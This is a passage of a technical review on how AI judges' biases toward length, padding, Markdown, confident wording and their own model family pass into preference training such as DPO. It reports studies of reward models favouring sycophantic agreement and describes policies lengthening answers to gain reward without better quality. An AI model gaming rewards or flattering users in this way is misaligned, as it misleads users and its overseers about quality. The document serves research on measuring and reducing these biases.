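The balance between length and quality shifts if large score gaps occur mainly where the answers differ in length rather than quality. The table shows what happens when one assumption of the example is changed at a time. It lists the chosen answers' average leads under the plain loss and the ratio of length to quality under each loss, all at the first update.

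| Case | Length lead, plain | Quality lead, plain | Ratio, plain | Ratio, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Length differs by 3.16 in 10% of pairs, otherwise not at all | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Length differs by 10 in 1% of pairs, otherwise not at all | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| b is 1 on half the prompts, 0 on the rest | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
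| b is 5 on 10% of prompts, 0 on the rest | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Half the pairs have equal quality | 0.44 | 0.33 | 1.37 | 1.00 |
| The same, with length differences three times as wide in those pairs | 1.30 | 0.33 | 3.99 | 5.00 |

In the second and third rows, length differences have heavy tails. They are usually zero and occasionally very large, with the same variance as before. With plain labels, an extremely long answer wins only one comparison, but weighting makes that win count for much more, so 1% of the pairs can restore the full ratio of 0.50. This effect occurs mainly early in training. A model that can represent both features and trains for long enough would come close to the judge's ratio from the labels alone.

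Bias that varies by prompt has a more lasting effect. Suppose a judge adds many points for length on one kind of prompt and none on the others, and the model can't tell the prompts apart. Each label from a strongly biased prompt still counts only once, so in the fifth row a linear reward trained on plain labels gives length 0.12 times the weight of quality, while squared matching learns the average bias, 0.50. A more flexible model might confine the bias to the prompts where the judge has it. *JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of what AI judges value, notes that one fixed set of weights can't express every trade-off that depends on the prompt.

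Pairs of equal quality increase the bias under every loss, since only length and noise decide which response wins. Weighting reduces the bias if the score gaps in these pairs are small, and in the sixth row it lowers the ratio from 1.37 to 1.00. It increases the bias when these gaps are larger on average than those in other pairs, as in the last row.

Training on pairs of equally good answers needn't do harm if the labels are random, because the errors cancel. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) tested DPO on Chinese–English translation. When the training data contained only clear preferences, the policy assigned preference probabilities close to 0 or 1 to held-out pairs that were supposed to be tied. When the data also included tied pairs, the average reward difference was below 0.4 on tied pairs, compared with more than 2.3 on clear ones. A judge that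 consistently favours the longer of two equally good answers would remove this benefit, because its errors wouldn't cancel.

A score ceiling can also shrink the gaps that come from quality while leaving those that come from style intact. On a scale from 1 to 5, a fluent but wrong answer might get a 4. The right answer can get at most a 5, so the gap is only 1. On another prompt, two equally mediocre answers might get a 2 and a 4 because one is padded, so the gap is 2. The next table compares the two pairs, with γ and η set to 1. The last column shows how much more reward padding gets than correctness late in training, if each pair trains one feature independently.

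| Loss | First push, padded pair | First push, right against wrong | Padding's eventual advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Margin | 0.88 | 0.73 | 1.0 |
| Loss weight | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.7 |
| Soft label | 0.38 | 0.23 | 1.0 |
| Squared matching | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

The plain loss already rewards padding as much as correctness. With a margin, a soft label or matching, a padded wrong answer gets 1 more unit of reward than a short right one. If the two answers are equally likely under the reference model and β is 0.1, the optimal policy is about 22,000 times as likely to give the padded wrong answer. Real training data would include many more pairs that bear on both features, so the example shows only the direction of the bias caused by two misleading gaps.

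Coarse scores near the top of the scale are common enough to matter. In Landesberg's main test, GPT-5's top-rated answer shared its score with at least one other answer in 99% of cases. Some tied answers had very different reference labels. When GPT-5 compared tied answers directly, its accuracy rose from 66.3% for small differences in those labels to 94.1% for large ones.

### Transfer, amplification and exploitation

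"The model inherits the judge's bias" can mean at least three different things:

- **Transfer:** the trained reward favours longer answers of equal quality because the judge did.
- **Amplification:** the trained reward values length more highly, relative to quality, than it would have without the score gaps.
- **Exploitation:** the policy gains reward by writing longer answers that are no better.

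A claim that training amplifies a bias needs a stated baseline, which could also be the judge itself. In the Gaussian example, weighting increases the bias in absolute terms but does not amplify it by either relative measure. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a study of surface biases in preference models, traces some of them to patterns in the training data and suggests that standard pipelines magnify subtle patterns. Those pipelines train on preferences, so such magnification would not by itself show that score gaps contribute.

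A policy's behaviour can also change a great deal while the reward's bias stays fixed. In the Gaussian example, quality and length each have a variance of 1/2 across answers, because the difference between two answers has a variance of 1 for each. Suppose squared matching produces a reward function with a weight of 1 on quality and 0.5 on length. The optimal policy at β = 0.5 raises average quality by 1 and average length by 0.5. At β = 0.25, both increases double. The answers become longer because the policy follows the same reward more closely.

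Shapira and colleagues derive a general form of this result. When optimization is weak, the change in a behaviour is approximately its covariance with the reward over the reference model's own answers, divided by β. A bias in the reward can therefore have almost no effect if the reference model almost always or almost never shows the behaviour.

Shapira and colleagues also tested whether bias in a reward predicts the effect of selecting answers by that reward. For each question in which a user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on about 30–40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger number of samples made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. The study measured sycophancy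 in reward models, but the same test would work for length bias in an AI judge's score gaps.

### How to test each claim

To test for transfer, a researcher would change only b. If the bias transfers, the trained reward's value for length should rise and fall with the judge's. *JudgeProfile* proposes a similar experiment, in which the same base model trains on the same answer pairs with different target trade-offs. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) suggests a way to produce the different scores. It locates directions inside a judge's network that can switch off its length bias and could in principle strengthen it. The researcher would then measure the trained reward on held-out pairs with the same content but different lengths. A correlation between reward and length over ordinary answers would not be enough to show bias, because longer answers may be better.

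In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) trained an "oracle" reward model on human comparisons of summaries and treated its scores as the truth. They relabelled the data with the oracle and built training sets of 30,000 pairs, with the share of pairs won by the longer summary ranging from 20% to 80% across the sets. They then compared plain DPO with squared matching to a reward model trained on the same labels. Matching gave higher oracle scores than plain DPO when the longer summary won at most 50% of the time or more than 60% of the time.

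The result shows that matching does not always inherit more bias than plain labels do. But the experiment changed how often the longer summary won, not how many points length added to the score, and the targets came from a trained reward model instead of an AI judge. To test the score gap, one could add bΔφ to the oracle's score differences for several values of b. The true Δq would then be known for every pair, apart from any length bias in the oracle itself.

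Testing for amplification requires a control that keeps every label and changes only the gaps. Chittepu and colleagues ran part of this test by training DPO on the same UltraFeedback labels with no margin, a constant margin of 1, the score gap as a margin, and the score gap as a weight. Comparing these runs shows whether the gaps change the result, but not why, because using real gaps also changes the average size of the training push and how much it varies between pairs.

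A better control is to shuffle the gaps, giving each pair the gap from another pair at random. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) recommends permuting computed scores for a similar purpose, since this breaks their connection to particular answers but keeps their distribution, which newly drawn random numbers may not match. A constant gap with the same average is a useful second control. *GAW-PO* (2026), which weights individual tokens of rejected answers in DPO, found that giving all tokens the average weight recovered much of the improvement in stability, though its learned weights still outperformed the constant by 2.09 points and random weights by 3.36.

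Claims about quality also need the shuffled run. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) trained reward models to rank human preferences by strength. Even random strengths beat plain training for three epochs (passes over the data) on held-out data from the training source, but not on RewardBench 2, a separate test. A method that uses strengths can therefore improve on the plain loss even when the strengths contain no information.

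The closest existing test of whether an AI judge's strength ratings are informative is in *SP^2DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Three language models rated how large and how certain the difference was between the responses in each of 59,960 UltraFeedback pairs, and these ratings set each pair's β between 0.03 and 0.3. The control drew each β at random from the same range. On AlpacaEval, with win rates adjusted for answer length, three models trained with the judges' values scored 0.8, 1.7 and 2.2 points higher than with random ones. This is some evidence that the judges' ratings were informative. But random draws don't preserve the average β, so the difference could partly reflect stronger or weaker training overall. Shuffling the judges' own values among the pairs would rule that out.

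Researchers should compare the ratio of length to quality in the trained reward, not length alone. In the Gaussian example, weighting by shuffled gaps leaves the leads at 0.33 and 0.65, while weighting by real gaps raises them to 0.51 and 1.02. A researcher who measured only length would report amplification even though the ratio had barely changed. Researchers should also keep the pairs the same, because filtering by score gap can change which model wrote the chosen answers. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, raising the minimum gap from 1–2 points to 3–5 increased the share of pairs in which a stronger teacher model had written the chosen answer from about 30% to 35–38%.

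A full shuffle destroys the gap's information about both quality and length. If gaps were shuffled only among pairs with similar length differences, they would still be larger, on average, where the length difference is larger, but they would no longer indicate which of the pairs with similar length differences differ most in quality. If training on these shuffled gaps gave length as much influence as the real gaps do, while quality lost influence, the extra reward for length would be coming from the length-related part of the gap.

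Measuring exploitation requires answers that the trained policy writes. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) proves that no test on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction of a reward from one that moves the bias to another feature, even with access to the true reward. The outcome also depends on which answers the policy tends to produce. In one of the paper's experiments, a length penalty cut the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens, but the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%.

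A test for exploitation should therefore track confidence and correctness as well as length. It should compare policies trained with real and shuffled gaps at several values of β, and measure quality with human raters or checkable answers so that the judge's bias doesn't count as an improvement. If the policy exploits the bias, its answers will get longer and earn more reward as β falls, without a matching gain in quality.

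## How much judges reward length and confident wording

In the previous section, b stood for the number of points a judge adds per unit of a surface feature, such as length, when quality is equal. To know how much bias a score gap contains, we need to measure b in points. Most studies of judge bias instead show a judge two answers, ask which is better, and count how often the longer or more confident one wins.

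Counting how often a judge prefers the longer answer shows the direction of its length bias but can be a poor guide to the bias's size. Suppose a judge adds 0.25 points to the longer answer. It will prefer the longer answer in every pair that would otherwise tie, which may be a large share of all pairs, but each gap will contain only 0.25 points of bias. Another judge might add 2 points for length, but only when the longer answer is already better. It would pick the better answer every time, but many of its gaps would be 2 points too large.

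### How often the longer answer wins

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four open-weight models summarise 200 *Guardian* science articles. Four judges (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-OSS-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1) then compared every pair of summaries in both orders. The longer summary won about 74% of the decided pairs, and winners were on average 13 to 14 words longer than losers.

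The judges also rated the strength of each preference from 1 (slight) to 3 (decisive). This rating is similar to a score gap, so it could show whether extra length makes a preference look stronger. But Zarei and colleagues report only that length correlated with which response the judges preferred, at about 0.25, and don't report whether the strength ratings rose with the difference in length.

Part of the 74% probably reflects good judgment, since a judge is usually right to prefer a full summary to one a quarter as long. GLM-4.5-Air, one of the four models, wrote first drafts that typically had only 23% of the target number of words, and it appears in half of the model pairings.

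The researchers removed most of the difference in length by making each model revise its summary until it was within 10% of the target length. The longer summary then won about 57% of decided pairs, so its advantage over chance fell from 24 percentage points to 7. Winners were only about one word longer than losers on average. We can't attribute the whole drop to length itself, because a model that has to write four times as much will also include more facts.

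Comparing AI judges with people helps separate a judge's bias toward length from the value of a fuller answer. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. A person compared each pair on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and 12 AI judges did the same with the answers shown in both orders. Averaged over criteria and languages, and adjusted for ties, the judges chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time and people chose it 60.2% of the time. Measured from 50%, which would indicate no preference, people's preference for longer answers was about two thirds as large as the judges'.

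The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each judge chose the longer answer than people did. It leaves out three small models that often failed to give a usable verdict; their averages ranged from −2.0 to +1.8.

| Judge | All criteria and languages | Overall quality only | English only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +11.3 | +10.2 | +14.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +9.9 | +8.4 | +10.8 |
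| Qwen2.5 72B | +8.9 | +5.1 | +14.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +6.8 | +6.5 | +11.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +6.6 | +5.4 | +9.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +6.2 | +3.4 | +10.4 |
| GPT-5 | +3.7 | +2.5 | −4.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.8 | +3.2 | +4.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | +2.2 | +3.7 | +3.3 |

In English, GPT-5 chose longer answers less often than people did, but in Spanish it chose them 12.4 points more often than people did. The English part of the benchmark used answers from older models and included summaries, so language may not be the cause. Either way, a judge's length bias varies with the data, so developers can't assume that a figure measured on one dataset applies to another.

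The excess also depended on how much longer the answer was. For overall quality, judges and people chose the longer answer about equally often (a difference of −0.2 percentage points) when the lengths differed by less than 25%. When one answer was at least twice as long as the other, judges chose it 9.1 percentage points more often than people did. This could be because judges add points in proportion to length or because they value extra content more than people do, and Mikhailov and colleagues point out that length and content vary together in their data. They recorded verdicts, not scores, but the pattern makes it likely that the bias in scores is largest where the lengths differ most.

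People rated the two answers equally good overall in 13.8% of comparisons. When an AI judge preferred one answer in these pairs, it chose the longer one 69.5% of the time, so length can decide the label when quality is roughly equal.

All these figures treat human choices as the standard. If people also overvalue length, the judges' total bias is larger than the gap between judges and people. Only one annotator labeled each comparison, and a second person reviewed the work, so it is hard to say how stable the human choices were.

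### Extra content or padding

Hu and colleagues give the most direct account of why longer answers win, by separating an answer's desirability from the amount of information it contains. A November 2023 version of GPT-4 compared GPT-4's ordinary answers with answers GPT-4 had written under special instructions. To test desirability, the researchers kept the amount of information approximately constant, as measured by conditional entropy (roughly, how unpredictable the text is given the prompt). Long answers full of broad, unrelated details lost to the ordinary ones well over half the time, as did biased, illogical and contradictory answers.

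Relevant detail had the opposite effect. When Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for detailed, relevant and logical answers, these beat its ordinary answers 70.2% of the time on AlpacaEval. The instruction changed several qualities at once, so the win rate doesn't measure length bias. The experiments show that this judge didn't reward added words regardless of their content, but not that it gave extra information the right amount of credit. Entropy rises with word count, and a judge could overvalue relevant but unnecessary detail without failing any of these tests.

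*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested whether AI judges favour padding. Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length, adding elaboration but no new facts. An unbiased judge should call each pair of original and expanded answers a tie. The paper measures bias as the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12 and GPT-4o −0.04, so neither favoured padding. The other three judges did, with scores of +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B.

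A second set of 25 pairs tested whether the judges noticed missing content. Each pair contained a complete answer and the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. Every judge chose the complete answer in at least 88% of the pairs, so the judges that were neutral about padding weren't ignoring length in general or favouring short answers regardless of what they left out.

Claude Sonnet 4's apparent preference for concision comes from a net difference of six pairs out of 50, which may be chance. The scores for Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro are much harder to explain by chance. But Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the padding, so the two Gemini judges may have favored the wording as well as the length. Some of the elaboration may also have helped readers, since an explanation can become clearer without new facts. Soumik had people compare answers with different formatting, but not the padded answers.

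Three of these judges also took part in the multilingual comparison with people, and the two tests rank them differently.

| Judge | Chose longer answers more often than people (points) | Net preference for padding |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +9.9 | +0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +6.6 | −0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.8 | +0.40 |

Claude Sonnet 4 may reward additional content more than people do but give little credit for padding. Gemini 2.5 Pro chooses between ordinary answers much as people do but readily accepts padding. Differences in the prompts and tasks may explain some of this contrast. The comparison with people is more informative for developers if the longer answers in their training data usually contain more content. The padding test matters more once a policy has started to lengthen its answers to gain reward.

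Judges may also rely on length when they have trouble telling which of two summaries is more informative. Zarei and colleagues equalised the summaries' lengths, asked the judges about each quality separately, allowed ties, and had them write an analysis of each summary first. When the summaries swapped places, the judges typically changed their verdict on informativeness in 42.7% of pairs, compared with 4.0% for fluency. This suggests that judges find informativeness hard to compare when lengths are equal, but the experiment didn't test whether they rely on length when it differs.

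### Longer, or much longer?

When a loss uses the size of the score gap, it also matters how the length bias grows with the difference in length. A judge might add a fixed number of points for every hundred extra words, or it might give the longer answer roughly the same bonus however much longer it is. The clearest evidence comes from human judges.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JUDGMENTBENCH*, recruited 51 lawyers to evaluate answers to 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers under instructions to produce excellent, good or intermediate work. In 99.3% of the pairs the lawyers compared, the answer meant to be better was also longer. The lawyers chose the answer meant to be better 66.9% of the time, and this rate barely changed with the difference in length.

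| Difference in length (words) | Better answer chosen |
|---|---|
| 3–337 | 64.0% |
| 337–595 | 67.1% |
| 596–961 | 70.7% |
| 962–3,171 | 65.7% |

A statistical test found no clear trend, which is a little surprising. Excellent answers were typically twice as long as intermediate ones but only 1.4 times as long as good ones, so the pairs that differ most in length should include more of the pairs intended to differ most in quality, and that should raise the rate. The lawyers may have found very long answers tiresome, or the instructions may have changed length more reliably than quality.

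To test whether length mattered, 12 of the lawyers judged 300 of their pairs again. The excellent answer stayed the same, but Claude rewrote the weaker one to be longer than the excellent one by about as much as it had been shorter. For example, if the excellent answer had 1,400 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new version had about 1,800. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

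Yang and colleagues interpret this with a simple model. Suppose being longer adds L to the excellent answer's win rate and being shorter subtracts L, while everything else about the answer adds Q. Then

0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L and 0.437 = 0.5 + Q − L,

so L is 13.3 percentage points and Q is 7.0. Length would account for about 66% of the excellent answer's original advantage. The estimate is imprecise: the 95% interval for the share left to other qualities runs from 6% to 57%. The researchers also caution that L isn't purely bias, because the longer rewrites may have contained more useful analysis.

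In the Bradley–Terry model, the 70.3% win rate corresponds to a reward difference of 0.86, and the 43.7% win rate to −0.25. These differences imply that being longer adds about 0.56 to the reward, while the other qualities contribute about 0.30. A reward model trained on many such verdicts with the plain loss could learn roughly these values. We can't tell from this conversion how many points a judge would add to a score.

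The lawyers therefore seem to have responded more to which answer was longer than to how much longer it was. If an AI judge responded to length in the same way, the score gap would shift by a roughly fixed amount in favor of the longer answer. Subtracting points in proportion to the extra words would then take too much from much longer answers and too little from slightly longer ones.

The evidence is mixed on whether AI judges give longer texts a fixed bonus or one that grows with the difference in length. In the multilingual comparison, judges favoured longer texts more than people did, and this gap widened as the relative difference in length grew, which suggests that the bonus isn't fixed. The study of summaries weakly suggests a fixed bonus. The longer summary won 74% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.48 between the verdict and which summary was longer, whereas the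 correlation between the verdict and the number of extra words was only 0.25. But the two figures may not cover the same comparisons, and a few very large differences in length can lower the second correlation.

### When separate scores favour the shorter answer

Yang and colleagues also gave the legal answers to GPT-5.4, a newer judge than those in the other tests. The answer meant to be better was almost always the longer one. When GPT-5.4 compared two answers directly, it preferred that answer 59.9% of the time, less often than the lawyers did.

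GPT-5.4 then scored each answer separately against a detailed marking scheme written by legal experts. The scheme awarded points for specific elements and deducted them for faults such as invented facts and irrelevant material. With ties counted as half, the answer meant to be better received the higher total only 42.7% of the time. Better answers earned more positive points, but the deductions outweighed these extra points. Removing the deductions brought the totals much closer to the intended order. A preference dataset built from these totals would usually label the shorter answer as chosen.

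The deductions may have been deserved, since a longer answer has more room for mistakes. The result still matters for score gaps, because they come from separate scores, while most tests of length bias use direct comparisons. The researchers found the same contrast with eight AI judges from several providers, all of which favoured the supposedly better answers more in direct comparisons than with the marking scheme. A bias measured in one format can shrink or even reverse in the other, depending on what the rating prompt rewards and penalises.

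UltraFeedback's rating prompts describe each score in general terms and don't list specific faults to deduct for, so the legal result may not apply to them. In the vitamin D record, for example, GPT-4 gave the two longest answers the highest ratings for instruction-following. A researcher could measure the bias in such ratings by having the judge score an answer and a padded version of it separately, under the actual rating prompt, and subtracting one score from the other. The length tests described here instead report how often an answer won.

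### Hedged and confident wording

Confidence is easier to isolate than length, because adding "I'm not sure, but" to a sentence leaves its factual content unchanged. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that inserts common phrases of certainty or doubt into 2,000 answers to factual questions and 823 pairs of answers to other instructions. The researchers tested five judges from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o. Most of the judges favored plain wording, followed closely by confident wording, and favored hedged wording least.

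In the factual part, the judge saw a question, the right answer and an answer to mark as correct or incorrect, so style should not have mattered. The table shows how often two of the judges marked GPT-4's answers correct.

| Judge and type of answer | Plain | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, correct answers | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, wrong answers | 53.2% | 38.4% | 12.8% |
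| Llama 3 70B, correct answers | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3 70B, wrong answers | 32.1% | 26.3% | 23.8% |

Hedging made the smaller judge reject right and wrong answers alike. Since 844 of the 1,000 answers were correct, its accuracy fell from about 87% with plain wording to 54% with hedged wording. The larger judge's accuracy fell by only about one point. Larger models in the study were generally less sensitive to the inserted phrases, so the worst figures here are weak evidence about the much stronger judges available at the end of 2026.

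These judges penalized confident phrases, so they weren't rewarding assurance in itself. A plain statement already sounds certain, and adding "very confidently" may make it awkward. In one benchmark answer, for example, 5 seconds is "very confidently the same as" 5,000 milliseconds. People checked the wording for naturalness, but clumsy insertions could still explain some of the difference between plain and confident answers. This is less of a problem when comparing confident answers with hedged ones, since both contain an added phrase.

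In a further experiment, the researchers added hedges to a stronger model's answers and compared them with a weaker model's answers. Over 30% of the AI judges' preferences switched to the weaker model, but human judges judged answers by whether they were correct. A training set built from these AI preferences would teach a policy to avoid expressing doubt, even when its answer was better.

All of these results concern verdicts, so they measure only the direction of the bias. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues, 2025) also shows its size in a hiring setting. Language models rated hedged and confident versions of answers to job-interview questions, giving the hedged versions an average of 2.61 and the confident ones 3.28. This difference of 0.67 points would directly affect a score gap. If a hedged answer deserved to score 0.67 points higher than a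 confident one, such a judge would on average rate them equal. However, employers may want candidates to sound confident, so a judge might penalise hedging more in an interview than in an answer to a factual question.

Whether a penalty for hedging is a bias also depends on how well the hedge reflects the chance that the answer is wrong. If a model is right 60% of the time on a type of question, an answer that expresses doubt is more useful than one that doesn't, but the same hedge makes a good answer less useful when the model is almost always right. EMBER's phrases were unrelated to how likely the answer was to be correct, which isolates the effect of wording but removes the main reason for hedging.

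UltraFeedback's separate honesty rating partly protects against a bias toward confident wording, because it rewards answers that admit what the model doesn't know. If a suitable hedge lowers an answer's helpfulness rating by a point and raises its honesty rating by a point, the mean across aspects stays the same. A single overall score has no such offset. This is a reason to look at the aspect ratings before averaging them, though GPT-4 may not have applied the honesty description as written.

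Reward models can have a similar bias. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that reward models gave higher scores to answers with high stated confidence, regardless of the answers' quality. A developer who takes score gaps from a reward model to avoid an AI judge's bias against hedging may therefore have much the same problem.

### Formatting and the judge's own model family

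Longer answers often contain headings and bullet points, so part of judges' apparent preference for length may be a preference for formatting. Soumik tested this with pairs of answers that had the same content, one in Markdown and one in plain prose. The net preference for Markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4 strongly favoured formatting even though it did not favour padding.

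Two human annotators compared 30 of these pairs and preferred the Markdown version 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time and the other four judges between 73% and 97%. With only two annotators, the human figure is uncertain, but a gap of up to 40 points is too large for readability alone to explain. The experiment again measured which version each judge preferred, not the size of the score gap. In every judge except Llama 3.3 70B, the preference for Markdown was stronger than any preference for padding, and a reward model can easily learn to detect Markdown features such as bullet points.

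A judge may also prefer answers from its own model family. Mikhailov and colleagues calculated how much more often a judge chose a related model's answers than people did, then subtracted the same excess for six unrelated judges to remove any advantage that AI judges in general give that model. In nine of 12 combinations, the judge favoured the related model by 5.2 to 11.0 percentage points. The effect was largest for overall quality and naturalness and smallest for safety.

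The exceptions make it hard to predict a judge's favouritism from its model family. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points but disfavoured those of the older GPT-4 by 7.0, while GPT-5 favoured the older GPT-4's answers by 11.0. Llama 3.3 70B slightly disfavoured its own. In the study of summaries, GPT-OSS-120b was the only model that judged its own work, and the win rate it gave itself was within 1.5 points of those from the other judges. Disagreements between judges about the same model reached about 15 points. Zarei and colleagues used summaries of nearly equal length for that test, which may have removed some stylistic differences that a judge could recognise.

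Own-family preference is a concern for UltraFeedback because GPT-4 rated its own answers. With four models drawn at random from 17, about 24% of prompts would include an answer from GPT-4, and about 43% would include one from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-4's answers received the highest mean rating, but GPT-4 was also among the strongest models in the pool, so the ranking doesn't show bias. Its lead over GPT-3.5-turbo was only 0.015 points, which is consistent with no bias, a small bias, or a bias that benefits both OpenAI models. To distinguish these, unrelated judges and people would have to rate the same answers. The published tests of own-family preference count choices, so they don't measure how many points of the gap between GPT-4 and, say, Falcon-40B-Instruct come from a familiar style.

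## What happens when models are trained on score gaps

Chittepu and colleagues ran the most direct test of score gaps in training, in a paper first posted in September 2025 and since revised. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on UltraFeedback's example answers, then ran several versions of DPO on the H4 team's binarized pairs. All versions used the same labels, a β of 0.1 and one pass over the data, and differed only in how they treated the gap between GPT-4's two scores.

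### The gap as a margin and as a weight

The researchers scored each model's answers with UltraRM and counted how often those answers scored higher than the plain DPO model's answers to the same prompts. They also ran AlpacaEval 2, whose length-controlled score estimates how often a model would beat a fixed reference model if their answers were equally long. The table gives averages over six training runs, and its last column shows how often the model's implicit reward agreed with GPT-4's preference on held-out pairs.

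| Use of the gap | Win rate over plain DPO | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Mean length (characters) | Accuracy on held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain DPO) | – | 11.7% | 1,800 | 71.15% |
| Constant margin of 1 | 54.9% | 11.7% | 1,823 | 71.18% |
| Gap as margin | 61.3% | 12.4% | 1,915 | 71.85% |
| Gap as weight | 53.7% | 11.0% | 1,836 | 72.05% |

With UltraRM, the score gap worked well as a margin but barely helped as a weight. On AlpacaEval, each method differs from plain DPO by about 0.7 points, which is within the scores' uncertainty. Using the gap as a margin scored 1.4 points higher than using it as a weight, but the two scores' uncertainty ranges still overlap slightly.

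A constant margin contains no information about which preferences are strong, yet its win rate was 4.9 points above an even split, compared with 11.3 points for the real gaps. So the constant margin achieved over 40% of the advantage without using the judge's gaps. The rest may not come from the gaps' information about preference strength either, because Chittepu and colleagues used the raw score differences, many of which are larger than 1, and a larger constant might also have won more often.

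A large margin also delays the point at which the push fades, so the policy keeps moving away from the reference model for longer. Runs with a second pass over the data suggest that this matters. The win rate rose from 53.7% to 59.5% with the weight and from 54.9% to 57.6% with the constant margin, but fell from 61.3% to 56.1% with the gap margin. Whether the margin or the weight looks better therefore depends on when training stops. Accuracy on held-out pairs fell by 2 to 3 points in every run.

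With the larger Llama-3.1-8B and a single pass, the methods ranked in the same order as with the smaller model. The gap margin won 59% of comparisons, the constant margin 55% and the weight 52%.

### Asking which preference is stronger

Chittepu and colleagues ran these versions as baselines for their own method, which needs no numeric scores in training. An annotator compares two preference pairs and says which preference is stronger. For example, most people would say the preference is stronger in the "#NAME?" pair than in the "nuclear family" pair. The researchers call this judgment a preference over preferences, or PoP.

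Write z_s for the model's reward difference on the stronger pair and z_w for its reward difference on the weaker one. The loss is

−log σ(z_s − m), with m equal to z_w, limited to between 0 and 10.

The model therefore has to separate the stronger pair by more than it currently separates the weaker one. Training computes this margin from a slowly updated copy of the policy and treats it as a fixed number. Otherwise the policy could reduce the loss by reversing the weaker preference. The margin starts at zero and grows on the model's own scale, so points on a judge's scale don't have to be converted into units of reward.

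The choice of comparisons matters as much as the loss, because each comparison trains the model only on the stronger of two preferences. If preferences are compared at random, one that is stronger than 90% of the others trains the model in nine out of ten of its comparisons, and one that is stronger than only 10% does so in one out of ten, so the stronger preference gets nine times as many updates. Random sampling therefore combines a margin with a weight based on the rank of the score gap. Iterative sampling instead compares every preference with two weaker ones, so that all of them train the model about equally often.

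The main experiment used UltraFeedback scores to determine which preference was stronger. Random sampling gave the best results, with a 62.4% win rate over plain DPO and a length-controlled AlpacaEval score of 14.2%. Its answers averaged 1,846 characters, only 46 more than plain DPO's. Iterative sampling won 57.8% of comparisons but reached 80% accuracy on held-out pairs, far above any other version.

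That accuracy doesn't seem to come from information about preference strength. When the researchers flipped half of the strength labels at random, which made the labels uninformative, accuracy under iterative sampling rose slightly. They say accuracy was high mainly because iterative sampling over-represents weak preferences. Flipping the labels did lower win rates for both kinds of sampling, which suggests that the strength labels help the policy write better answers.

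Another noise test by Chittepu and colleagues suggests the opposite. Labels were more likely to be flipped for preferences of similar strength, and a temperature controlled the overall amount of noise. If strength means the raw score gap, then at the highest temperature, 16, even the most lopsided comparison is correct only 64% of the time. Yet random sampling won 59% of comparisons at that temperature and 56% at the lowest. They interpret this as robustness to noisy annotation, but it could equally mean that the strength labels contribute little to the win rate.

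To test the method without UltraFeedback's scores, the researchers drew 5,000 preference pairs and asked GPT-4.1 which of two preferences was stronger. It labeled 7.9% of the comparisons as ties, and on the rest its answers matched the ordering of UltraFeedback's score gaps 75.4% of the time. The policy trained on GPT-4.1's answers beat plain DPO in 62.2% of comparisons, versus 56.9% for the gap margin and 50.7% for the weight. Its AlpacaEval score was 11.1%, compared with 10.4% for the gap margin and 7.7% for plain DPO.

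This advantage is hard to interpret because the PoP policies received two updates for every pair in the data and the baselines received one. On the full dataset, the researchers gave the baselines a second pass to compensate, and none reached 62.4%. They didn't repeat that check on the small datasets, where a related test suggests that the number of updates could matter. With 7,500 pairs, the gap margin won 60% of comparisons. PoP with random sampling won 57% with the same number of updates, 71% with twice as many and 77% with four times as many. The paper's claimed 17-point improvement over the gap margin on small datasets compares the 77% with the 60%.

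### Soft labels

MMPO, the soft-label method of Kim and colleagues, improved on DPO in every setting they tried, but by very different amounts. They trained Google's Gemma models either on UltraFeedback with GPT-4's scores or on Reddit answers scored by users' votes. The table shows the results on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers from 1 to 10.

| Model | Source of the gap | DPO | MMPO |
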